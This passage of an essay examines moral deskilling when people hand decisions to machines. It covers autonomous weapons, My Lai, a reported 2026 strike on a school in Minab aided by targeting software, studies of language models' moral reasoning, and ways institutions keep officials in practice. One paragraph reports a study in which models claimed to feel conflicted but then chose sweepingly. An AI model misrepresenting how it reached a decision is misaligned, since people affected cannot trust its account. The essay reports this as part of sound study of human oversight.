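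One objection is that soldiers already make snap decisions in terrible conditions, with little time for moral reflection. Vallor accepts this, but says it still takes a remarkable amount of moral knowledge to keep a military operation from descending into chaos. She says that not every commander has this knowledge, and that the great danger comes when nobody in the chain of command does. Her position is easier to defend than the claim that every soldier must learn virtue in battle, but she supports it with general theories of expertise, not studies of soldiers.

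### The helicopter at My Lai

Hovd thinks Vallor's argument works only if military virtue is entirely separate from ordinary virtue. If military courage is just courage in a different setting, a decent person who joins the army already knows a good deal about right and wrong. She has to learn what is going on around her and how to use her equipment, but she does not need a new character. New weapons would change the practical skills she needs but would not take away her ability to recognise an atrocity.

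He gives two reasons for rejecting a separate military virtue. First, it would undercut civilian control of the armed forces. If only people with experience of war could judge whether soldiers were behaving well, the US Congress would be no better able to judge its generals than Vallor's inexperienced supervisors are to judge their robots. Second, the average modern soldier sees too little combat to form habits from it, so soldiers who have military virtues must have built them on something they already had.

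Hovd's main example, which Vallor also uses, comes from the My Lai massacre. On 16 March 1968, US soldiers murdered between 347 and 504 unarmed people in the Vietnamese village of Son My. The army had suspected that the village was an enemy stronghold, but the soldiers met no resistance. Warrant Officer Hugh Thompson, who was supporting the operation in an observation helicopter, tried to stop the killing when he realised what was happening. At one point he landed between fleeing villagers and the advancing troops.

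Drawing on a biography by Trent Angers, Hovd argues that Thompson's upbringing had prepared him for this moment. His family valued discipline and integrity, and denounced racism while living in Georgia. He had been a Boy Scout and was active in the Episcopal church. Hovd thinks someone with this background could plausibly supervise autonomous weapons too.

A biography of a hero is weak evidence about where heroism comes from, since biographers tend to look for its roots in childhood, and many former boy scouts presumably behaved badly in Vietnam. But My Lai is also a problem for the idea that war teaches restraint, because the men who did the killing were in the same war as Thompson and had not learned any. People can suffer lasting damage, called moral injury, from taking part in killing. *A Taste of Armageddon*, a paper on autonomous weapons, treats this damage as a deterioration of character.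 If that is right, combat can destroy the virtues that Vallor wants it to build, and keeping soldiers out of it might sometimes protect their judgment.

### What Vallor can answer

Vallor can reply that her argument doesn't require a separate kind of virtue, only that part of the skill is local, as Shepherd thinks most moral skill is. In the 2013 paper she says that military virtue keeps soldiers "morally continuous with society", and that courage and compassion call for different things in battle than in civilian life. A kind person who has never worked in a benefits office may still overlook the letter from the hospital. Similarly, a good person watching a drone's video feed may not be able to tell a farmer digging beside a road at night from someone burying a bomb, while a soldier who has patrolled such roads has a better chance.

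This reply also fits Thompson's case. His upbringing may explain why he was willing to confront his own side. But he also had to work out from a helicopter that he was watching a massacre and not a battle, and knowing what battles look like presumably helped. Once he had recognized the massacre, he needed no military experience to know it was wrong. Supervisors of automated weapons will seldom have a massacre in plain view, and will more often see one figure on a screen, labelled "combatant".

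The objection about civilian control is harder to answer. Vallor could say that Congress sets the army's aims and judges its conduct afterwards, with witnesses and plenty of time, whereas a supervisor has to overrule a decision as it happens. People can judge that a surgeon was negligent without being able to operate. But this answer conflicts with her claim that supervisors must have more experience and practical wisdom than the people they supervise, because most members of Congress have less experience of war than generals do. Vallor would do better to keep only her narrower claim from 2013, that a person who overrules particular decisions must have learned by making similar ones.

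Hovd's point about the average soldier is a weaker objection. If few soldiers see enough combat to learn from it, automation has less skill to erode. But Vallor's more modest claim requires only that some people in the chain of command have experience, and an army that starts with few such people could run out of them sooner.

Distance alone may do little harm to soldiers' moral judgment. Rebera and Wood (2025) argue that martial virtues still matter when soldiers fight from far away, and say that drone pilots in Ukraine have clearly demonstrated this by their moral conduct. These pilots usually still look at the person on the screen and decide whether to attack, so they continue to practise moral judgment in war. Their conduct is evidence that people can use this judgment through a camera, but not that they would keep it if software chose the targets.

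### What an army can do with more weapons

Hovd thinks moral deskilling is a real concern but that Vallor has looked for it in the wrong place, because soldiers act as part of an institution and some of their moral skill depends on that institution.

Hovd takes this idea partly from the medieval philosopher Thomas Aquinas, who held that commanders need practical wisdom to give orders and subordinates need it to carry them out. A soldier must therefore consider whether an order serves the common good, rather than obey blindly. She can do this only if her role, her training and the army's rules connect her actions to the army's purpose. Hovd also draws on the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who argued that a notebook can be part of how someone remembers. On this view, an institution can be part of how someone makes moral judgments.

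Hovd concludes that it is mostly harmless for moral knowledge to move from soldiers' heads into equipment and procedures. For example, an army might keep a reliable list of schools and hospitals so that pilots don't have to recognise them from the air. The danger is that the institution as a whole will lose the knowledge.

Hovd thinks this could happen because of scale. He quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who points out that an army can kill many more people just by buying more autonomous weapons, since they do not each need a person to supervise them. Governments also have less reason to hold back when they are not risking their own soldiers.

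Scale can create a moral problem by itself. Suppose target planners wrongly approve one civilian building in every thousand targets. An air force that strikes ten targets a day will hit one about every hundred days. If it buys enough weapons to strike a thousand targets a day, it will hit about one a day. The planners' error rate has not changed, but a level of checking that may once have been defensible no longer is. An officer who reviews one target at a time would have no reason to notice the change.

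Hovd gives the real example of the US drone campaign against the Taliban and al-Qaeda. Harold Koh, legal adviser to the State Department under President Obama, defended the strikes by saying that nothing about drones as such broke the laws of war, and that the United States had used air strikes against enemy leaders since the Second World War. Hovd objects that Koh considered the technology in isolation. Because drones were cheap and put no pilots at risk, the government could use them far more. Koh also left out what it is like for civilians to live with armed aircraft constantly overhead.

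Hovd concludes that leaders are more likely than operators to suffer moral deskilling, because they are responsible for the campaign as a whole. "Deskilling" is a stretch, since nobody in these examples has become worse at judging. The leaders face a harder problem, like the skier from the 1970s in a modern race. But Hovd has identified a difficulty that is missing from Vallor's argument, which is that a general could have long experience of firefights and still not see what ten thousand separate strikes add up to.

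### Getting to know an opaque machine

Someone still has to decide how much to hand over to a machine, often without being able to see how it works, and Wood and Rebera think this decision itself calls for practical judgment. A targeting system may correctly identify an enemy soldier but miss that he is bathing or enjoying the sunshine. Such details can make people doubt whether they should kill him, even though the law allows it. Designers cannot train a system on every fact that might matter, either in this case or in that of the girl whom Scharre's team never considered shooting.

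They suggest that a commander can get to know an opaque system as a handler gets to know an animal, by learning the signs that it is reaching its limits. This seems sensible if the system stays the same. But they also mention that developers may retrain a system within weeks or months, in which case the commander would have to learn the signs again.

They answer the worry about deskilling with a rule that commanders should delegate to such systems only as a last resort. They imagine a meter of a commander's remaining capacity for judgment, running from 100 (full capacity) to 0. A commander who has handed over a task should end the day close to 0, and if she has plenty left, she delegated too early. Following this rule would give commanders a lot of practice, but it would also leave them exhausted every evening, with nothing in reserve for a night attack. In a war, they would face heavy pressure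 to delegate sooner than the rule allows, especially if the enemy was already doing so.

Wood and Rebera concede that even a careful commander might always hand the same task to a machine because doing so saves her the most effort. She would then lose that skill, and they know of no "surefire method" for preventing this. In targeting, a likely candidate is the slow work of checking images and records to find out what a building is used for, which is when someone would notice that it was a school.

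### Learning from a war

A state can also learn from its mistakes after a war. The British inquiry into the 2003 invasion of Iraq concluded in 2016 that the government had joined the war before exhausting peaceful alternatives. Officials then reviewed how information and advice on national security reach ministers.

Some scholars of international politics worry that states will lose this ability if they use AI to help decide whether to go to war. Investigators may be unable to reconstruct why a system gave the advice it did. Agencies may cut the time for checking its output until checking seems pointless. A system trained on past conflicts may also steer a government towards repeating what states have done before. These are predictions. Software could equally make inquiries easier by recording which warnings it displayed and who dismissed them, though the public can use those records only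 if the government releases them.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a US strike hit a primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. Iranian state media said the dead included 168 children and 14 adults, the television station KEYT reports. International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) puts the number of children at 123.

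O'Connor reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) that the attackers struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, software made by the American company Palantir. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Maven combined radar, satellite images, intercepted communications and other data into a single picture of the battlefield. It also proposed which unit should attack a target, and how.

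The school stood on the same block as buildings used by the naval force of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, on land that had once been part of their base. The New York Times (2026) found from satellite images that the school was fenced off from the base sometime between 2013 and 2016. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) adds that an outdoor play area is visible on Google Earth from as early as 2017. Anyone who looked at recent pictures could therefore have had doubts about the target.

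The US government has not published an official explanation. In March, according to Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026), reports emerged that military investigators had provisionally found the United States responsible and blamed outdated targeting data. KEYT reports that an independent investigation sent its findings to US Central Command in April. Members of Congress demanded their release in July, as Stewart and Ali reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026). In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) cited a Bloomberg story that the Pentagon would withhold the report until after the November elections. The Pentagon had still not released the findings by 26 November.

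Until it does, the public has to rely on press reports, many of them based on unnamed officials, and these emphasize different causes. The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people. Semafor explains that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared old and new satellite photographs. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report that officials ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency", even though the targeting platform displayed alerts. International Business Times UK says that the unreleased Pentagon review also blames reliance on Palantir's system and cuts to the staff who work to prevent civilian harm. Semafor's sources contradict the claim about Palantir's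 system, saying that AI was not to blame.

The table sets out whether a loss of moral skill could explain each of the reported failures.

| Reported failure | Could lost moral skill explain it? |
|---|---|
| Reviewers worked from outdated information | Possibly, if experienced reviewers would once have asked for a newer picture; otherwise they simply lacked the facts |
| Officials ignored warnings to recheck | Possibly, but they may have understood the risk and put speed first |
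| The Pentagon had cut its civilian-harm staff | No, the remaining staff could be as skilled as ever and have too little time |
| Planners relied too much on the software | Possibly, but automation bias would look the same |

Moral deskilling could have contributed to three of these failures, but each can be explained without it. To show that it played a part, investigators would need to know how well the same planners, or others like them, had spotted such mistakes before using Maven. They would also need to account for the pace of the attack. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, although planners had presumably prepared many of them in advance. Former officials told O'Connor that the software largely did what its designers intended and that the people using it may have been unable to keep up, which can happen without any loss of skill.

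Armies also made this kind of mistake before they had AI. In 1999 US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The US government said its planners meant to hit a Yugoslav military agency and that their maps and databases did not show the embassy at its current address. A single disaster also doesn't show how often reviewers catch errors in time, and that rate would fall if they were losing their skill.

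The Minab reports fit Hovd's account better than Vallor's. According to the technology news site The Decoder, the US military missed a note saying that one of its targets was a school, so it apparently had the information it needed somewhere in its records. The institution failed to get this information to the people who approved the strike, or to make them stop when its own software prompted them to check. None of these reports suggests that anyone knew children were in the building and thought it acceptable to attack. More combat experience would probably not have helped a reviewer who was looking at an old photograph. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want an automatic check against public services such as Google Maps, which could have flagged the school for human review.

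## Whether the loss would matter if machines judged well

An automatic check against an online map might have caught what people missed at Minab. If software became good enough at spotting exceptional cases, the benefits officer could lose all her skill at it and the woman in hospital would still get her money. We could then fairly ask whether anyone was worse off.

### What officials need the skill for

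The most obvious use of the officer's skill is to catch the computer's mistakes. Around 2019, Humanising Machine Intelligence pointed out that AI systems can be easy to fool and struggle with cases unlike any in their training data. Systems now cope much better with unfamiliar cases, but they still make mistakes that someone has to find.

Even a computer that judged every case correctly could go offline for a week, and staff would have to take over. How much moral skill they would need depends on what else the organization could do in the meantime. A benefits office could keep paying everyone until the computer came back, which takes no judgment, but an intensive care ward has no similarly easy option.

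Moral views also change, and somebody has to update the machine to match. Humanising Machine Intelligence calls this performing "moral upgrades" and argues that AI systems are inherently conservative because they learn from past data. Software trained on the decisions of the early Dutch student-grant officials would have learned to give girls less, and it might have matched those decisions very accurately.

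"Inherently conservative" is too strong, though. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports that ChatGPT's advice on perhaps the two most famous dilemmas in ethics became more utilitarian from one version to the next (roughly, more willing to harm one person to save several). ChatGPT may have absorbed its users' leanings or its developers'. It may also be easier to build a model that adds up lives than one that respects rights. None of these explanations involves anyone weighing the arguments and concluding that the utilitarians were right. So a model's standards can drift as well as go out of date, and people need moral skill to notice either.

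Someone also has to decide whose standards the machine should have. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx, an early program that learned from a medical ethicist. For each case, such as a patient refusing treatment, the ethicist rated how strongly each possible response bore on four duties and said which response was right. The program then worked out a rule that explained all her answers. It could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed. Language models learn from far more people, but their developers still have to decide what a model should do when those people disagree.

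Little of this has to be the benefits officer's job. The Dutch officials were probably not the first to object to smaller grants for girls. New moral views often come from the people a rule hurts, and from campaigners and voters. Officials can help by spotting the damage early, as Colleen Taylor did when she warned about Robodebt.

### A good life and a fair hearing

Some philosophers think moral skill would matter even if nobody needed it for anything. Ferdman belongs to a tradition in which a good life consists partly in developing and using human capacities such as reasoning, caring for others, creating things and persevering. In an example she borrows, being on the summit of Mount Everest is valuable because of the abilities that climbing takes, so someone who arrives by helicopter misses most of that value. An official who copies the right decision from a screen is in a similar position.

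A different argument, which Humanising Machine Intelligence traces to Kant, is that treating people with respect may partly consist in using moral skill to think about decisions that seriously affect their lives. If a computer takes a fraction of a second to waive the deadline for the woman in hospital, she is unlikely to feel wronged. But if the decision were whether to take her children into care, she might well want a person to have thought about her, even if she knew that the computer would reach the same answer.

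A computer could write a letter about how hard the decision had been. Researchers at Harvard's Ash Center tested four leading models on difficult ethical tradeoffs for their paper *Crocodile Tears*. The models reported feeling conflicted but then made sweeping, decisive choices. The mother would learn little from such a model's letter about how it had decided.

The law professor Eric Posner has another reason for wanting a person to decide close calls. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes a 2026 lecture in which he said, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." But human decisions aren't always easy to argue about. Courtney Cox, another law professor, thinks the debate about a right to a human decision has overlooked how often judges are unsure what they ought to do. Frazier and Cox (2026) point out in *Scaling Laws*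 that people often struggle to explain their decisions too.

If agencies owe people a human decision in grave cases, they also owe them someone who can make it well. An officer who reads the mother's file carefully but can't tell which facts matter hasn't exercised judgment in her case. On this argument, moral deskilling would wrong her even if the officer always agreed with an accurate computer.

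In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) imagines an AI that acts in everyone's best interests and decides better than people do, so that it becomes illogical for them to decide anything themselves. He compares this to a conservatorship, in which a guardian makes decisions for someone who can't make them in their own interest. Krook argues that no reward can compensate for losing one's autonomy, and recalls that American slave owners defended slavery by saying their slaves were happy.

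Loss of autonomy is a good reason to be wary of software that chooses people's jobs and partners. It is a much weaker reason to keep officials in charge of benefit claims, because claimants have never decided their own claims. A woman in hospital whose payment might be stopped loses no autonomy when an accurate computer replaces an unreliable officer.

### Skills that nobody misses

People have lost many skills without much regret. Ferdman recalls that Socrates, in Plato's *Phaedrus*, warned that writing would weaken people's memories. He may have been right, but few people would give up writing to remember better. Hardly anyone in a rich country can hunt for food or weave a basket. Ferdman accepts that such losses can be harmless, because new tools free people to learn other things. She objects only to the loss of core human capacities, such as forming relationships or reasoning about what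 to do.

The officer's skill includes some of each. Knowing what a hospital letter looks like and where to find it in a file is more like basket-weaving. Caring what happened to the woman, and seeing that it excuses her, is a core capacity if anything is. If the officer forgets how to search a file but still uses her sympathy and judgment with family and friends, Ferdman has little reason to object.

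The skill was also unreliable before machines began deciding. Federal judges differed widely in how harshly they sentenced similar people, and a claimant assigned to a poor officer got no benefit from a good one in the same office. According to *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors*, supporters of artificial moral advisors expect them to be more consistent and impartial than people. Landes and colleagues note that some writers who care mainly about results would rather leave moral decisions to a morally superior machine, though most philosophers would not.

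Automation could also give people time for harder moral work. Humanising Machine Intelligence suggests that if robots did the shopping and cooking, parents could be more involved with their children. Technology can also create new ways to do good. Helping the world's most vulnerable people once meant moving to where they lived, but people can now do it from home. The benefits officer could use the time she saves to visit claimants who are too ill or confused to fill in a form, which would take more moral skill than checking dates. But her employer decides how that time is used, and may cut her job instead, as happened to the Dutch typists.

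### Advice from a chatbot and a newspaper ethicist

The case for letting machines decide is much stronger if they judge well. The best-known evidence is *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025), which compared advice from GPT-4o with advice from The Ethicist, a New York Times column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. Americans rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas, and the model's advice scored clearly higher on every measure except nuance.

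These ratings measure how good the advice seemed, which may partly reflect how well the model writes. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* makes this objection to an earlier study that compared ChatGPT with university undergraduates. Some of the newspaper's dilemmas may also have been in GPT-4o's training data.

A newer comparison addresses several of these problems. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) used 20 dilemmas that the column had published after GPT-4 came out in March 2023. They gave the model one of Appiah's replies as a guide to style. The judges were 100 members of the public, 69 business students and an expert panel of 17 academics and clergy. People who rated a single piece of advice found the model's and Appiah's about equally useful. People who saw both, without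 knowing which was which, preferred the model's 57% of the time. The experts chose it 55.5% of the time, but there were too few of them to rule out chance. They showed no sign of seeing flaws the public had missed. GPT-4 is much weaker than the models available now.

People who write to an advice column have already noticed a moral problem and picked out the facts that matter, which is the skill the benefits officer seems most likely to lose. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) tested models on this skill. In the first experiment, six models analysed 12 published dilemmas, and nearly 600 people judged the models' answers at least as good as ordinary people's on every measure. The researchers then wrote 12 new stories that avoided morally loaded words and included irrelevant details. On these, three of the six models were worse than ordinary people at identifying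 what mattered morally. The other three models and professional philosophers did about as well as ordinary people.

The second experiment was a demanding test for the models because the researchers compared each model's first answer to a story with the best human answer. The models also dated from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may well have closed the gap.

More recently, *MoReBench* (2025) scored models' answers to structured cases against philosophers' lists of the points a good analysis should cover. The answers covered only about 60% to 75% of the points. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, thought this scoring was unfair, because nobody puts every relevant point into one answer. They asked the models to write the lists instead. On 100 cases, the lists from three leading models covered 84% to 89% of the philosophers' points. In a larger comparison, 11 models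 added more than twice as many new points as they left out.

Most of the models' extra points were about how to reason, such as separating facts from assumptions or presenting both sides fairly, so having more points doesn't mean that the models saw twice as much. On harms and benefits, rights, duties and the obligations of a role, the models had 1,448 points that the philosophers lacked, and the philosophers had 1,330 that the models lacked. A very small model also covered 81% of the philosophers' points, so the test may be easy. Zhu and Lazar limit their conclusion to structured dilemmas, and accept that a model could still fail where it has to work out for itself what matters.

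Officers sometimes help by finding a third option, such as continuing the payment while they ring the hospital. Models seem good at this too. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026), people's compromises won only 29% of comparisons with those of three models, and their attempts to see the dilemma in a new way won 24%. Models are less good at ignoring irrelevant details. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) found that such details could shift models' judgments by 30% or more in some cases.

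The opposite worry is that a model will apply a rule when it should make an exception. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Some versions made the defendant more sympathetic, and some made the lower court's decision consistent with precedent. The judges were influenced by sympathy for the defendant, while GPT-4o followed precedent, as law students had. No change to its instructions made GPT-4o behave more like the judges. In his lecture, Posner added that judges were inconsistent and sometimes mistaken about which jurisdiction's law applied to a case, whereas the models made no errors.

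According to a 2025 Washington Post column, the experiment shows either that judges are fallible or that they have superior wisdom. The experiment can't settle which, because a defendant's likeable qualities are not obviously a reason to decide an appeal differently. The hospital stay, by contrast, bears directly on the deadline's purpose. A model could ignore a defendant's likeable qualities and still take the hospital stay into account.

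Wood and Rebera argue that people can respond to situations in ways machines cannot, because nobody can write this ability down as rules. If anyone could, they say, programmers would probably have done it already. But the models in these experiments learned from examples, much as officers do, not from written rules. In structured cases they now do at least as well as most people. It is less clear whether they would notice a hospital letter that nobody had pointed out to them.

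### When the officer and the computer disagree

A better computer makes the officer's skill harder to use. Suppose a computer decides all 2,000 files in her yearly caseload and gets 8 wrong. She reads the same files without seeing its decisions and gets 40 wrong, and her mistakes are unrelated to the computer's. Each file has only two possible outcomes, so the officer and the computer disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong. The table shows approximate results for this case and two others, all with invented numbers.

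| Files the computer gets wrong | Files the officer gets wrong | Files they disagree about | Disagreements in which the officer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 40 | 48 | 8 |
| 1 | 40 | 41 | 1 |
| 8 | 200 | 206 | 7 |

In the first case, the computer is right in 40 of the 48 disagreements. If the officer overruled it every time, the agency would make her 40 mistakes instead of the computer's 8. If the computer improved until it got only one file wrong, she would be right in one of 41 disagreements. A sensible officer would learn to defer to the computer, even in the one case where it is wrong.

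Her disagreement is still useful, because the 48 files include nearly all of the computer's mistakes. A colleague could find them by looking into 48 files instead of 2,000. The last row shows what deskilling would cost. If the officer got 200 files wrong, her colleague would have to look into 206 files to find 7 mistakes, and might reasonably stop bothering. (An agency that paid her to read every file would save little by having the computer, but the same reasoning applies to a sample.)

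For this to work, somebody has to be able to tell who was right. Sometimes a fact settles it, as when a call to the hospital confirms that the woman was there. Even if the computer is the better judge, the officer has good grounds to overrule it when she has a fact it lacks. If they have the same facts and weigh them differently, her colleague has nothing to check and can only add a third opinion.

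A person can catch a machine's mistakes only if her own mistakes are different. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), the best models matched the majority verdict of a group of people about 88% of the time, roughly as often as those people agreed among themselves. But the models agreed with one another even more often, and they relied on different moral grounds than people did. A second model might therefore miss the same exceptional cases as the first, and a person might catch some of them even if she were less accurate overall.

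### If machines become better at exceptions

If machines become more reliable than people at judging exceptional cases, including finding them in a messy file, the argument that officers must correct the computer's judgment largely fails. Officers would still be useful as an independent check, or when they have information the computer lacks, but they should seldom overrule it just because they would have weighed the facts differently.

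However well a computer judges, people may need to take over from it, because an excellent system can break down as easily as a poor one. But this is a reason to preserve human judgment only where decisions can't wait and no second system can make them, so it is stronger for a hospital ward or a warship than for a benefits office.

Assuming that machines judge well weakens the argument from changing values the least. A machine's reliability is measured against some standard of good decisions, so it can't show that the standard is right. The software that copied the Dutch officials would have scored very well against their own decisions. A better machine might also propose better standards, and people might be wise to consider them. But if people accepted those standards without being able to assess them, they would be relying on the machine for the standards they use to decide whether to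 trust it.

People also need moral skill to find out whether the machine is better, since no later event can settle whether a claimant deserved mercy. The benchmark in all these comparisons was in some way human, coming from newspaper readers, philosophers or a majority vote. Somebody would have to repeat the comparison for each new version of a model, because its moral advice can change when its developers update it. This is a reason for a society to keep some people who are very good at judging exceptional cases, but it may need only a few hundred of them, and not every benefits officer has to be one.

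Ferdman's reason also still holds, since a capacity can be part of a good life even if a machine has more of it. Chess players still enjoy the game although computers beat them easily. But her reason is about how people should live, and it doesn't imply that they must use their moral capacities at work. It would be wrong to give the woman in hospital a worse chance of keeping her payment so that an officer could lead a fuller life. If office work no longer exercised people's judgment, they would have to exercise it elsewhere.

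The claim that some people deserve a human decision would also still hold if machines judged better, but the human decision would then be more likely to be wrong. That added risk is hard to justify for a late form, though some people might accept it in graver cases. In a second experiment by Meincke and colleagues, 72.6% of participants preferred a human expert's advice to an AI's before they had seen any, and 53.2% still did when they could read both and knew which was which. But participants were imagining themselves as someone else with a dilemma and had nothing to lose. A mother who might lose her children could reasonably want either the more accurate judge or a person who decides face to face.

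## What institutions can do to keep people in practice

Even if a society needs only a few hundred people who are very good at judging exceptional cases, somebody has to keep them in practice. Institutions could, for example, reserve some cases for people to decide or train officers with chatbots. Hardly anyone has tested whether such measures preserve moral skill. Most of the evidence comes from other skills, so its relevance depends on which part of the benefits officer's work each measure would exercise.

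### Hand flying and star sights

Aviation regulators have worked on this problem for years. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued an alert, *Manual Flight Operations*, that encouraged airlines to promote flying by hand when appropriate. In a later alert, the FAA asked airlines to write its advice into their policies and reinforce it in training and proficiency checks. That alert listed the simulator study by Casner and colleagues as related guidance. Much of this advice is voluntary, and the European regulator, EASA, states in its own bulletin that the recommendations are not mandatory. In 2016 the FAA still had no good way to tell how often airline pilots flew by hand.

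Practice probably helps. In the test of 126 airline pilots, recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience did. *Manual Flight Operations* (2024), by RASG-PA, a safety group for the Americas, describes an airline survey in which the 5,650 respondents generally thought that pilots can lose manual skills without regular practice.

But the first alert focused on a skill that may have needed the least help. Casner and colleagues found that pilots could still fly by hand fairly well but had become bad at keeping track of where they were. The FAA's later *Flightpath Management* (2022) also covers how pilots monitor a flight and manage the automation. A benefits agency could easily repeat the original mistake by drilling officers in working out payments by hand, which is simple to teach and test, while doing nothing to help them notice a letter from a hospital.

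Tests can also shift towards measuring how well people use the machine. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, airlines once assessed pilots on their manual flying, but assessments now focus heavily on how well pilots manage automated systems. An agency that tested its officers only with the computer on would learn very little about whether they could work without it.

In the 2000s the US Navy stopped teaching officers to navigate by the stars because satellite navigation seemed to have made this unnecessary. By 2015 it was worried that an enemy could jam or hack GPS, and the Naval Academy began teaching star navigation again. It helped that merchant officers still had to learn the skill, the textbooks were still in print, and students could check their answers against a GPS receiver. A benefits agency that lost the ability to recognise hardship would have no such answer to check against,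 and other agencies might have lost the ability too if they had bought the same software.

### Ninety files a year

The simplest remedy is to reserve some cases for people. Humanising Machine Intelligence argues that human overseers of automated systems grow complacent, but that requiring human input at every stage would defeat the purpose of automating. It suggests that AI systems instead ask people to decide a random sample of cases. This might keep officers familiar with ordinary files, but exceptional cases are too rare for a random sample to give officers enough practice in judging them.

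In the earlier example, the system settles 1,800 of the officer's 2,000 cases a year, including 8 exceptional ones that it fails to recognise. Suppose the agency reserves a random 5% of the settled cases for her to decide without help. That gives her 90 files a year, or ten days' work at her old pace of nine a day. On average they contain 0.4 exceptional cases, and in about two years out of three they contain none. To see an average of four exceptional cases a year, she would have to decide 900 files, half of what the system settles.

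| How the agency picks the officer's practice files | Files a year | Working days | Exceptional cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 5% of the files the system settles | 90 | 10 | 0.4 |
| Random 5% of all files, including those the system would refer | 100 | 11 | 1 |
| Random half of the files the system settles | 900 | 100 | 4 |
| 86 random settled files plus 4 known exceptions | 90 | 10 | About 4 |

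A random sample is still useful for checking the system. If 100 officers each read 90 files, the agency reviews 9,000 files, including about 40 exceptional cases, which is enough to learn roughly what the system is missing. Some officers would overlook the exceptions, so it would help if two people read each file separately. The agency could then collect the exceptions they found, add refusals that a tribunal had overturned, and use them to train everybody.

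Reserving live cases so that officers can practise puts those claimants at greater risk of a wrong refusal if the computer is more accurate than the officer. The agency can avoid most of this risk by running the computer on the same file and hiding its answer until the officer has decided. If the two disagree, a colleague reviews the file before anyone sends a letter.

Humanising Machine Intelligence also suggests keeping some systems run entirely by people. An agency might leave one office in ten without the software. Officers there would see about 20 exceptional cases a year, as before, and would provide the comparison group that most studies of deskilling lack. This is the most complete remedy for lost practice but one of the most expensive, and the kind of decision claimants got would depend on where they lived.

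### Planting a letter in the file

The method in the last row of the table uses the fewest resources to show the officer more exceptions. The agency takes four exceptional cases from its collection, changes the names and dates, and slips them in among 86 live files. She sees as many exceptions in ten days as she would in a hundred days of random files. Similarly, some airport X-ray machines project pictures of weapons onto images of real bags, then show the screener whether she spotted them.

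Planted files also have an advantage over the old job, because the officer can find out the same afternoon that she missed a letter. But the feedback reflects only the judgment of the people who chose the files. If they disagree among themselves about a case, it is better to discuss it with her than to mark her answer wrong.

The agency would have to choose these files carefully. Four exceptions in 90 is about ten times the real rate, so officers might start to see hardship where there is none. Some planted files should therefore contain an excuse that seems valid at first but isn't. The exceptions also need to keep changing. Airline training covers only a few familiar instrument faults, which may be why it did not help the pilots in the simulator. Similarly, an officer who saw the same hospital letter every year would learn to spot such letters but might not learn to recognize other kinds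 of hardship.

Vallor's doubt that people can acquire virtue in a simulator applies more to courage than to noticing exceptional cases. A letter looks the same in a planted file as in a live one, and an officer who cannot tell the files apart has the same reason to read both carefully. But the officer cannot learn from a planted file how to defend a waiver to an impatient supervisor, or how to live with having refused someone who turned out to be telling the truth.

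In medical education, *Deskilling dilemma* (El Tarhouny and Farghaly, 2026) similarly recommends that hospitals schedule practice sessions without digital aids, in which trainees accept some inefficiency and risk as part of learning. It also recommends feedback and reflection exercises to rebuild moral skill. It is an opinion article and reports no trial of either proposal.

### Deciding before looking

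An agency could keep its officers deciding every case by showing them the computer's answer only after they had recorded their own. Many clinicians already prefer to work this way. In *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, Partridge, Gillespie and colleagues (2025) interviewed 30 clinicians who screen for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Most were from Australia and New Zealand, and 25 had used AI tools in their work or in research. Seven were melanographers, who photograph patients' skin and pick out the spots that a doctor should examine.

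The experienced clinicians usually made up their own minds first, then consulted the AI for reassurance or for a second opinion on the few cases that still puzzled them. One family doctor's practice deliberately examined every patient before running any AI analysis. A dermatologist said that if you press the AI button first, you never find out what you would have thought.

They were more worried about beginners. Three melanographers had noticed new colleagues using the AI as their guide. A doctor called it "an excuse for not becoming an expert yourself". This led some of them to conclude that beginners seem to have the most to gain from AI advice, but that perhaps only experts should use it, because it takes an expert to recognise when the advice is wrong.

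These are opinions from people the researchers reached largely through their own professional networks, and nobody measured the clinicians' skill. One interview points the other way. A melanographer said she relied heavily on the AI when she started, but less as she saw more skin and more diagnoses. She was learning from the diagnoses, though, and a benefits officer seldom gets such clear feedback.

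Deciding before seeing the AI's answer keeps people in practice, but bad advice can still sway them. In the second and third laptop experiments, participants answered first, and the AI's advice still influenced them. Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight*, also cite research on "false confirmation", where a clinician stops looking because the AI has made the same mistake. Estimates of how often this happens range from 5% to 30% of clinical decisions, depending on how accurate the clinician and the AI are.

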